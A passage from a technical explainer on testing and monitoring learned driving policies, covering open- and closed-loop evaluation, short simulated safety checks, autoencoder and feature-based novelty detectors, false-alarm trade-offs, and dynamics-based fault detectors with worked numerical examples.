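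Progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, while the collision subscore reached only 0.45. The collision subscores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little to compare. Bench2Drive also multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, so a car that hits another and finishes the route can score 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. An engineer worried about crashes should compare open-loop scores with closed-loop crash rates, which these correlations do not cover.

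Some errors also take longer than four seconds to matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red one and eventually runs out of time. In NAVSIM, driving this slowly lowers the progress subscore by about 2%. Because recorded cars never react, NAVSIM can also miss the hard braking or swerving that a policy would cause by cutting in front of another car.

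### The case for recorded data

Closed-loop tests also have serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that testing one model in CARLA takes hours, and that the model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. A single run therefore cannot reliably separate two policies that differ by 3 points. An open-loop test on fixed recordings gives nearly the same score every time. It can also process thousands of scenes in parallel, because no scene depends on the policy's previous action. The 2024 NAVSIM competition scored 463 entries from 143 teams.

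Recordings also contain real sensor data, whereas CARLA's images come from computer graphics. A network may fail on those images for reasons that would never arise on a road, or succeed because they are simpler than real ones. If a policy fails to notice a lorry in low sun, a recording of that lorry can expose the fault without putting anyone at risk.

Open-loop scores may also be more reliable within a single architecture. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study by Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as the company scaled up one architecture. The relation did not hold across architectures. A team enlarging one network could therefore use open-loop scores from recordings to track its progress, but would have less reason to trust those scores when it changes the architecture or, as with openpilot, the training method.

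*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing a test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other road users react. The openpilot results support that advice, because the strictest use of the open-loop test, rejecting every policy with a higher error, would have discarded the two policies that could drive.

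### Testing the next second before driving it

A car can also run a short closed-loop test while it drives. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) let a learned policy act only after it has passed such a test. The test simulates the next second several times, changing the traffic differently each time, and counts collisions. Despite its name, the method does not estimate value from recordings.

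Their policy merges onto a motorway. It controls acceleration and steering, and it learned by reinforcement learning with a reward of 10 for reaching the target lane, −10 for a collision and smaller terms for progress and comfort. The check works as follows:

1. Copy the current traffic scene into a simulator several times.
2. In each copy, replace one of the K nearest drivers with one that ignores everybody else and holds an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared.
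3. Simulate each copy for one second, with the learned policy driving the merging car.
4. Calculate the share of copies that contain a collision.
5. Execute the learned policy if this share is no higher than a threshold, ρ_max. Otherwise, hand control to a conventional driving model.

With M replacement behaviours, the collision share is

P_C = (1/KM) Σⱼ Σᵢ cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the copy in which driver j follows behaviour i contains a collision, and 0 otherwise.

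Four neighbours and three behaviours give 12 copies. If the policy collides only when the car ahead brakes, P_C is 1/12, or 8.3%, so a threshold of 10% would let the policy drive despite this danger. Adding four cars farther away would lower P_C to 1/24, or 4.2%, although the danger is the same. With a threshold of zero, a single simulated collision triggers the fallback, however many copies there are.

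Without the check, the learned policy reached its goal in 32% of merges and collided in 48%. With a threshold of zero, the learned policy was in control 76% of the time, and the combined system reached the goal in 99.8% of merges with no collisions. Raising the threshold gave the learned policy more control and caused more collisions.

Hart and Knoll report running 250 episodes for each threshold, but no whole number of successes out of 250 gives 99.8%. Even if the collision count is exact, 250 merges without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

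It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the learned policy. Hart and Knoll describe the fallback in one place as a lane-following model and in another as Mobil, a set of rules that also changes lanes. If the fallback can change lanes, it may have completed many of the merges itself. Hart and Knoll do not report a test of the fallback alone, which would have settled this.

They argue that a policy which handles all the altered scenes has either met similar situations in training or generalises well to new ones. One second without a collision is weak evidence of either. Their policy also collided in nearly half its merges in the scenario it was trained on, so most of those collisions probably had little to do with novelty. The experiment shows that a short simulation can stop a poor policy from acting at bad moments, but not that the check recognises unfamiliar situations.

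### Drivers outside the simulated set

The check covers only the behaviours its designers thought to include. A real driver may brake much harder than 2 metres per second squared. In a hypothetical case, the merging car follows another at 15 metres per second with a gap of 3 metres, the learned policy holds its speed, and the check runs every 0.2 seconds with a threshold of zero.

Repeating the check helps only if the fallback can still avoid a crash when the check first predicts one. If the car ahead brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the check first predicts a collision after 0.8 seconds. The gap is then 2.36 metres and shrinking by 1.6 metres per second, so the fallback can avoid a crash by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the check predicts a collision sooner, after 0.4 seconds. The gap is again 2.36 metres but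 is shrinking twice as fast, so the fallback would have to brake at about 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage.

None of the replacement drivers steers, so the check also misses a neighbour who moves into the same gap as the merging car. It changes one driver at a time, so it misses dangers that arise only when two drivers act at once, such as the car ahead braking while the car behind accelerates. Covering every combination for four neighbours would take 81 simulations instead of 12, and eight neighbours would take 6,561. Hart and Knoll suggest replacing several drivers at once in future work.

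The "actual world" was itself a simulation in which the other drivers followed known rules, so the copies could use the same rules for every driver that the check had not replaced. On a real road, the car would need a model to predict how all of those drivers behave. An error in that model could make the check miss a collision even if the replaced driver did exactly what the simulation assumed. The fallback might also meet traffic that its own rules do not cover.

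Engineers can search for dangerous behaviour by computer instead of listing it by hand. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, did this for a learned cruise control in a simulator with two cars and no steering. Their most successful method, adaptive multilevel splitting, narrows the search in stages towards scenes with shorter and shorter times to collision. They added the scenes it found to the training data, retrained the policy and tested it on 1,000 dangerous scenes. The policy collided in 27 of them, compared with 182 when the added scenes came from a random search and 328 when they came from a search on a regular grid. A conventional rule-based driver had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenes.

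## A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

Hart and Knoll's check can find only the dangers that its designers thought to simulate. A novelty detector doesn't require designers to anticipate specific dangers, because it compares the current situation with the training data. Richter and Roy tried this on a camera-guided robot. One network predicts collisions from the camera image, and a separate network, an autoencoder, measures how familiar the image is. When the image is unfamiliar, the robot ignores the prediction and switches to a cautious default behaviour.

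According to Lütjens and colleagues, the collision predictor was trained by supervised rather than reinforcement learning, and the obstacles were static. The same novelty detector could monitor a policy trained by reinforcement learning, since it needs only the training images. But it would treat a situation as familiar even if the policy had met it only early in training, when the policy still drove badly.

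### Driving beyond the measured space

A cautious robot drives slowly enough to stop within the space it has measured to be clear. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared and has measured 2 metres of clear floor, its top speed is 4 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot driving 50% faster needs 4.5 metres to stop and must rely on a prediction about the 2.5 metres of floor it has not measured.

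In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter (2017) first predicted the probability of collision from a partial map. Using this learned probability instead of the usual safety rule, the robot drove up to twice as fast as with conventional planners, without colliding. He then adapted the method to camera images, because a camera shows useful features well beyond the range at which a robot can measure geometry reliably.

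The map-based version handled unfamiliar situations with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a cautious prior and depends less on it as similar examples accumulate. For example, the prior might assume a 50% chance of collision and count as much as 10 examples. Two similar examples without a collision would lower the estimate to 5/12, or 42%, and 200 would lower it to 5/210, or 2.4%. A deep network working on raw images does not count similar examples this way. Richter and Roy also doubted that common methods of estimating a network's uncertainty would be accurate for images very unlike the training data, so they added a separate detector.

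In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. In novel ones, it drove cautiously, which let it collect new training images safely. It labelled these images itself, and Richter reports that the robot could start with no training and gradually become familiar with more types of environment.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) report in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* that the robot was a model race car driving through a hallway, and that Richter and Roy acknowledged that real roads are much less structured. Even so, Richter and Roy claim that the detector lets them deploy the system in arbitrary environments without worrying whether it has the right training. That would require the detector to recognise nearly every unfamiliar environment, and the prior behaviour to be safe in all of them.

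### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Its middle layer, the bottleneck, is much smaller than the image. If f is the compressing half and g the rebuilding half, the reconstruction of an image x is x̂ = g(f(x)), and the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference over the K pixels:

e(x) = (1/K) Σₖ (x[k] − x̂[k])²

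Training adjusts f and g to make this error small on familiar images. If those images show a hallway, the few numbers might represent the positions of the walls and the direction of the corridor. They would not represent trees or parked cars, so the reconstruction of an outdoor image should be poor. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) gives this reason for using reconstruction error to measure novelty.

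Richter and Roy also trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and showed that it could identify letters as novel. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang repeated the test in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021). They trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers of 50 units on 30,000 images of digits, each with 784 pixels. It classified all 100 test digits as familiar and all 100 letters as novel.

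### Setting the threshold

Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images, so the detector flags 1% of those images. The false alarm rate on new images of the same kind may be higher, because training reduced the error on the training images specifically. Engineers can avoid this by setting the threshold on separate data. *EvoEye* (2026) does this when it tests an autoencoder as a monitor for Apollo, a complete driving system. It sets one threshold for a 1% false alarm rate and another for 5%.

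A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a detector that checks every image. At 20 images a second, it flags one image every five seconds on average, although flagged images tend to come in runs. Among static obstacles, a false alarm only delays the robot. If the robot drives 50% faster than the baseline and wrongly slows to baseline speed on 1% of a familiar route, it is still 49% faster over the whole route. With false alarms on 20% of the route, it is 36% faster.

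A road vehicle would need a much lower false alarm rate, and the training errors may not show where to set the threshold for it. If engineers want one false alarm in 100,000 images but have only 30,000 images, they can set the threshold just above the largest error and count no false alarms, but the true rate may still be above zero. For SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, Stocco and colleagues (2020) address this by fitting a smooth curve (a Gamma distribution) to the errors from normal driving. They point out that the curve never quite reaches zero, so it gives a false alarm rate even for thresholds that few or no recorded errors exceed. This estimate is reliable only if the curve fits the rarest errors well, and there is the least data for those.

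Another remedy is to ignore brief alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tests a classifier that recognises risky traffic situations rather than novelty, but its alarms flicker in the same way. In 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, the classifier raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames. A filter with hysteresis, which makes the alarm harder to switch on or off than a single threshold would, reduced this to 0.98%. However, filtering delays the fallback. If an alarm must last for ten images at 20 images a second, a car on a motorway travels about 12 metres before the fallback takes over.

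### Unfamiliar images with small errors

No threshold helps if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Rausch and colleagues showed this by leaving the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of the training set. The autoencoder still recognised letters as novel, but it missed 83% of the unseen digits. It had presumably learned to reproduce pen strokes in general, and a 3 has much the same strokes as an 8.

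Plain images are also easy to reconstruct. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and have a standard deviation of 50 in an ordinary street scene. If the autoencoder captures 90% of the variance, its mean squared error is 250. In thick fog the standard deviation might be 10, so an autoencoder that reproduced only the average brightness would have an error of 100, and the detector would score the fog as more familiar than the street.

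This happened in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2020), which trained an autoencoder on images of real roads from the Udacity self-driving dataset and tested it on images from a model car on an indoor track. The track was plainer than the roads, and the autoencoder flagged none of its images, which had a smaller average error than the training images.

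Varied training data make the problem worse, because the autoencoder has to learn to reproduce a wide range of scenes. In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 11,000 images of American roads on clear days. Its errors were only slightly higher for night images, and it barely distinguished clear days from rain, fog and snow. They note Richter and Roy's earlier warning that autoencoders may work poorly on highly varied images.

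Ranjbar and colleagues' own method doesn't reconstruct the image. A network converts each image into 256 numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar features. The novelty score is the squared distance between the new image's features and the average features of the training images, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix. This score, a form of the Mahalanobis distance, clearly separated night and bad weather from clear days. Clear-day images from Karlsruhe, Germany, also scored as more familiar than American images taken in bad weather. That ranking is reasonable for a vision system that struggles with rain, but the score would be a poor warning for a policy that has never learned German road signs.

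### Differences that do not matter to the driver

Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, although most pixels don't matter for driving. In an image of 160 by 60 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 24 of the 9,600 pixels. If the autoencoder erases the pedestrian and is off by 50 at each of those pixels, the error rises by about 6. If a new shop front covers a tenth of the image and the autoencoder is off by the same amount there, the error rises by 250. The detector may therefore raise an alarm for the shop and miss the pedestrian.

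To compare what the images mean to the perception system, Rausch and colleagues first shrink the bottleneck to seven units, one for each known digit, and adjust the other layers. This reduces the share of unseen digits missed from 83% to 8%. They then run the digit classifier on both the original image and its reconstruction, and call the image novel if the two classifications differ. This version missed none of the 100 unseen digits and none of the 100 letters, but it flagged 20% of the familiar digits, up from 8%. They accept this trade because a false alarm is less critical for safety than a missed novelty, though whether that holds on a road depends on what the car does after an alarm.

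Driving also has no equivalent of the seven digits, because a steering angle varies continuously. Engineers would have to decide how far two angles can differ before the image counts as novel.

### Using the driving network's own evidence

Chen and colleagues instead restrict the detector to the parts of the image that influence the steering. Their 2019 version uses VisualBackProp to trace the steering network's output back to the pixels that contributed most to it, producing a saliency map in which lane edges might be bright and clouds dark. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these maps rather than the original images.

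They also replace mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the map x and its reconstruction y:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes the averages but not the variances or covariance, so the score hardly falls. In one of their examples, a brightened image and a noisy one had nearly the same mean squared error, about 91, but the brightened image scored 0.98 and the noisy one 0.64.

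Chen and colleagues trained this detector on the Udacity roads and tested it on 500 held-out road images and 500 images from the indoor track. The average similarity between images and their reconstructions was about 0.7 for the road and close to zero for the track. The detector flagged every track image. Saliency maps with the old error measure separated the two sets less clearly, so both changes helped.

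Their 2020 version drops reconstruction and trains the detector to predict the steering error directly. If p(x) is the predicted steering angle and y the human driver's, the target is

n(x) = |y − p(x)|

The detector receives the saliency map and the ten numbers from which the steering network calculates its angle. Both networks train at the same time, but the detector's training does not alter the steering network. To supply examples of large errors, Chen and colleagues also train the detector on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to mislead the steering network:

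x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the steering network's loss, and ε limits the change to each pixel. In one example, a change too small to see moved the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees.

The task-aware detector did about as well as the alternatives on images from a different dataset, but better on altered images. As the attack strength ε grew, its score rose along with the steering error, whereas ordinary autoencoders could not distinguish the attacked images from the training images. Since the detector had trained on attacks of this kind, a test with brighter images is more informative. Brightening raised both the steering error and the task-aware score, while the autoencoders' scores hardly changed. This result also weakens a 2019 argument by Chen and colleagues, who counted SSIM's tolerance of brightness changes as an advantage.

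A saliency map may omit a pedestrian if the steering network has never learned to respond to pedestrians, and the detector then loses its most important evidence. The detector is also less independent of the policy than Richter and Roy's, because it takes its inputs from inside the steering network. All these tests used recorded images. Chen and colleagues suggest that a car could slow down or alert a human when the score is high, but they did not test such a car.

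### Does unfamiliarity predict mistakes?

A detector is useful to the extent that the policy does worse on the images it flags. Ranjbar and colleagues checked this with SegNet, a network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on. They trained it on 729 clear-day images and tested it on another 100 clear-day images and 115 night images. Night images looked less familiar and SegNet made more mistakes on them, but results varied widely, and it made few mistakes on some well-lit night scenes.

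In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran a larger test on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven camera views. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. Their novelty score, like Ranjbar and colleagues', uses features from inside a network. It measures how rare a frame's features are under a statistical model of the training frames.

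Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor for LaneSegNet | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of features averaged over all cameras | 0.636 |
| Novelty of road-focused camera features | 0.679 |
| Novelty of features in a bird's-eye view | 0.729 |
| Trained on failures, using camera and bird's-eye features | 0.780 |
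| Trained on failures, using only the finished lane map | 0.825 |

The best novelty score flagged 16% of the 4,439 test frames. The average map error was 0.66 metres in those frames and 0.47 metres in the rest, so the score missed many frames with poor maps. A monitor trained to recognise failures from the finished map did better, and adding the network's internal features gave no clear improvement.

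Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with VAD, a network that plans the car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if it was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average. A monitor using VAD's internal features scored 0.868, while one using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. As with openpilot, such distances are weak evidence about actual driving, but the internal features also gave no clear benefit when failure was defined as getting too close to other road users or touching the road's edge.

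These results favour training monitors on failures when engineers have recorded enough of them. They are weaker evidence against novelty detection in a truly new environment, because the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames and may have included few real novelties. Advani and colleagues cite a study of trajectory prediction by Julian Wiederer and colleagues in which a novelty score was better than a monitor trained on errors at finding new scenarios, but worse at predicting errors. Either kind of camera monitor might miss black ice, which can look like wet tarmac and may be detectable only from how the car responds to its controls.

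### How false alarms change the overall risk

Suppose that one driving situation in 1,000 is novel, and that the detector flags 90% of novel situations and 1% of familiar ones. The policy crashes with probability 1 in a million in a familiar situation and 1 in 100 in a novel one. The fallback controller crashes with probability 1 in 10,000 in either. These figures are invented, but they show how the parts interact. In a million situations:

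| Situation | Number | Controller | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 989,010 | Policy | 0.99 |
| Familiar, false alarm | 9,990 | Fallback | 1.00 |
| Novel, alarm | 900 | Fallback | 0.09 |
| Novel, no alarm | 100 | Policy | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 3.08 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are correct, or about one in 12, because familiar situations are so much more common than unfamiliar ones. The detector is still worthwhile because it cuts the crash rate from about 11 to about 3.1 per million situations. False alarms account for about a third of the remaining crashes, since in familiar traffic the fallback is 100 times as dangerous as the policy.

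When engineers lower the threshold, each extra false alarm adds about 0.0001 expected crashes and each extra novel situation caught prevents about 0.01, so one catch offsets about 100 false alarms. The next table compares the example with other settings. Its last column assumes that the fallback is no safer than the policy in novel situations and crashes in 1 of every 100 of them.

| Novel situations caught | Familiar situations flagged | Crashes per million, safe fallback | Crashes per million, fallback no safer in novel situations |
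|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | No detector | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 1% | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| 97% | 5% | 6.3 | 15.9 |
| 100% | 20% | 20.9 | 30.8 |

The last row has the error rates of Rausch and colleagues' final detector. A detector that misses nothing would almost double the number of crashes in this example, even with the safe fallback. Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed novelties. That is right when comparing one false alarm with one miss, but here there would be nearly 200,000 false alarms for 1,000 novel situations.

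The benefit also depends on how common novel situations are. If one situation in 100,000 is novel, the same 90% detector raises the risk from 1.1 to 2.0 crashes per million. The detector lowers the risk only if more than about one situation in 9,000 is novel.

The calculation also assumes that the policy is no worse in the novel situations the detector misses than in those it catches. If the policy crashed in 5% of the missed situations, with the same average crash rate over all novel situations, the total would be 7.1 crashes per million instead of 3.1. This could easily happen with a detector based on reconstruction error, which tends to miss fog and small pedestrians.

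### A fallback that is no safer

If the fallback is only as safe as the policy in novel situations, and less safe in familiar ones, every setting in the table is worse than having no detector. Catching more novel situations doesn't help, because the fallback crashes in them as often as the policy does, and each false alarm adds risk. If the fallback were as safe as the policy in both kinds of situation, the alarms would not change the number of crashes.

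A fallback can share the policy's weaknesses. Hodge and colleagues list faulty cameras that produce blurred images among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. A detector may correctly flag the blur, but a fallback that uses the same camera to find the lane will be relying on the same bad images. A fallback that uses radar might keep its distance from the car ahead, though it could still lose the lane.

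Richter and Roy's robot had an easier task than a car on a motorway. In a hallway with static obstacles, slowing down gives the robot time to measure the space ahead, and nothing runs into it from behind. A car that slows down abruptly on a motorway can itself cause a collision. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify the immediate response to each alert and assess its effects before deployment.

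In the example with a 90% detector, the fallback must crash in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 alarms for the system to be safer than the policy alone. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 alarms without a crash. The car would produce that many alarms in about 330,000 situations, but about 3,300 of those alarms would be false, so the test would provide little evidence about how the fallback copes with real novelty.

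## Detecting a change in how the vehicle or road behaves

A car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes on a patch of black ice, where it loses 1 metre per second of speed every second instead of the 6 it would lose on dry tarmac. A policy that learned to brake on tarmac would allow 52 metres to stop, but on the ice the car needs 312. The camera image resembles an ordinary wet road, and the speed a tenth of a second later, 24.9 metres per second, is also an ordinary reading. Only the response to the brakes is unusual, since on tarmac the speed would have fallen to 24.4.

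A transition-based detector checks for changes in how the vehicle or road behaves. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. Engineers train a dynamics model on normal driving, as they do for model-based evaluation, and run it alongside the policy. The novelty score increases with the gap between the predicted next state and the real one.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call an anomaly *sensory* if it changes only what the policy observes, and *semantic* if it changes how the environment responds to actions. Dirt on a camera lens is a sensory anomaly, and ice on the road is a semantic one.

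A car driving straight at constant speed moves almost the same way on ice as on tarmac, so a transition model has nothing to detect until the car brakes or steers. The model can also miss a car that strays onto the wrong side of the road, because the car still responds normally to its controls.

### Emergency braking in CARLA

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023), a two-page student abstract that describes its results as preliminary, tests a transition-based detector on a driving policy. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches an obstacle, and the policy chooses every tenth of a second whether to brake or accelerate. The policy receives the car's speed and an estimate of the distance to the obstacle, which a vision network produces from camera images. It was trained by reinforcement learning in clear midday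 weather.

A second network, M, learned to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its input includes recent distances, speeds and actions, because the simulated car responds to the accelerator with a delay. The prediction error is D = M(s, a) − s′, where s′ is the state that follows. In familiar conditions the errors should scatter around zero, so the detector tests whether their average over the last T steps is too far from zero to be chance:

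t = D̄ / (σ/√T)

Here D̄ is the average error and σ is the errors' normal spread, which a third network predicts for each situation. Suppose a fault shifts every error by 0.3σ. After 10 steps t is 0.95, which could easily arise by chance. After 50 steps it is 2.1, just beyond the usual 5% limit of about 2.0.

Gardille and Ahmad tested two changes, each large enough that the policy sometimes hit the obstacle. The AUROC, here the chance that a changed situation scores higher than a familiar one, was 0.82 when the car's acceleration was increased by 10% and 0.93 in heavy rain at sunset.

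The rain made the vision network overestimate distances, which can look like a change in the car's dynamics even though they stayed the same. If every distance comes out 20% too long, the obstacle seems to approach by 3 metres in a tenth of a second when the car has moved only 2.5. If every distance were instead 5 metres too long, the obstacle would seem to approach at the right rate, and the detector might miss the error.

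Gardille and Ahmad consider the test significant only with more than 50 samples, which take over five seconds to collect. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second stops in about four seconds. The detector could therefore recognise a change that built up during the approach, but it would be too slow for a patch of ice that affects the car only once it brakes. They claim a low false alarm rate without giving a figure, and did not connect the alarm to a fallback controller.

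### Prediction error and disagreement

A single network can predict badly simply because it has learned badly. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same recordings. Each network gives a mean and a variance for every variable in the next state, so it can allow for outcomes that vary by chance. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), draws 200 possible next states from each network and keeps the error of the closest one:

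h = min over all 1,000 draws of (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝ[i] − s′[i])²

where n is the number of variables in the state, ŝ is the drawn state and s′ the observed one. Taking the minimum means that a transition counts as familiar if any of the draws comes close to it.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks, including a pole balanced on a cart and a robot arm that pushes an object. They disturbed the machines in five ways, such as changing their mass or adding a constant to each action. With severe disturbances, changes of up to 100% from the original values, PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the task. With changes of 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. They regard these misses as tolerable because the policies still earned nearly the same reward. That seems reasonable for a car too, since 1% weaker brakes add only about half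 a metre to a 52-metre stop.

Ensemble disagreement uses the same kind of networks but ignores what happens next. With M networks, it measures how widely their predictions ŝₘ spread around their average s̄:

u = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

Suppose five networks predict speeds of 24.38, 24.39, 24.40, 24.41 and 24.42 metres per second for the braking car. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.0002. On ice the actual speed is 24.90, so even the closest prediction has a squared error of 0.23. Disagreement stays low on ice because the networks have all learned the same thing about tarmac. In Haider and colleagues' tests on the pole-balancing task, a score based only on the spread of predictions had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for prediction error. Disagreement is better suited to states with little training data, where it can rise before the car acts.

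### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single readings misses a fault that makes every prediction slightly wrong. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess from one reading to the next:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, ν the average error in normal driving, and k a small allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. The maximum keeps g from falling below zero, so a long period of good predictions cannot offset a later fault.

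In the following invented example, eₜ is the difference between predicted and actual deceleration, in metres per second squared, after the car brakes on a slightly slippery road. Both ν and k are 0.5, the threshold is 4, and the car takes ten readings a second.

| Reading | Error e | Added to the sum | Sum g | Distance since braking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 m |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 m |
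| 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.5 m |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 10 m |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 12.5 m |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading, after half a second and about 12 metres at motorway speed. A detector triggered only by a single error above 3 would not have raised an alarm. The number of readings needed is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount each reading adds. If the errors averaged only 1.3, each reading would add 0.3, and the alarm would take 14 readings and about 35 metres. On black ice, with an error of 5, the alarm would take two readings.

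Cumulative sums also suit faults that persist, such as a smudge on a lens. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests neglected such faults by adding noise that was independent from one step to the next. Their own tests use noise in which each value depends on earlier ones:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the last value carries over. Their detector, DEXTER, does not predict the next state. It computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks, for each state variable over the last ten steps. An *isolation forest* then splits the data repeatedly at random values, and windows that need few splits to separate from the rest count as anomalous.

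When medium-strength correlated noise affected the readings in the pole-balancing task, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM had 0.60. With a cumulative sum added to both detectors, DEXTER raised the alarm after 13 steps on average and PEDM after 133. When a strong force pushed the pole, PEDM needed about one step, while DEXTER had raised no alarm by the end of the 200-step episode. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. The target for both thresholds was an alarm in 1% of fault-free episodes. This is easier to interpret than a rate per reading, but road journeys have no standard episode length.

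### Nine faults in one simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, using one trained policy in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and at each step it fires one of three engines or does nothing. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs. Each fault was tested in 20 runs of 500 steps and began at step 166. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and how long it took to raise an alarm. A run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault began.

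| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings (regime switch) | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
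| Every movement magnified | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements magnified gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings that arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements magnified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Window statistics are simple summaries of recent readings, and a density estimate measures how rare the current state was in normal runs. Several detectors easily found the faults in the first four rows, because those faults make the readings themselves look wrong. Late readings are harder to detect because each one is a real reading from up to ten steps earlier. If a car takes ten readings a second, a ten-step delay at motorway speed would mean the car is 25 metres ahead of the position its policy is using.

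The fault in the last row most resembles black ice, since the craft responds abnormally only when it takes a particular action. PEDM's score there may be low partly because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as anomalous, whether or not the main engine is firing. If the engine fired in 30% of those steps and a detector recognised all of them but none of the others, its AUROC would be only 0.65. But PEDM also raised no alarm within the run, so the counting doesn't fully explain the low score.

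PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, and the longest average delay, 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal transitions, and many of its scores rose after a fault without reaching the threshold. Window statistics had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, and an average delay of 49 steps.

They present these results as a demonstration of the benchmark. The ranking and the delays may not hold for a car, because a car's surroundings are far harder to predict than a lander's descent.

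### Comparing runs at the same moment

The AUROC values in that table come from a *matched-time* comparison. Many earlier benchmarks compared scores after a fault with scores before it in the same run, which favours any detector whose score tends to rise during a run. Prediction errors often rise this way, for example when a lander touches the ground.

A detector whose score is the number of steps since the start is useless for finding faults. Yet every score after step 166 is higher than every score before it, so its AUROC is 1.0, even in a run without a fault. A matched-time comparison compares the score at step 300 of the faulty run with the score at step 300 of a normal run with the same starting conditions. This detector gets the same score in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

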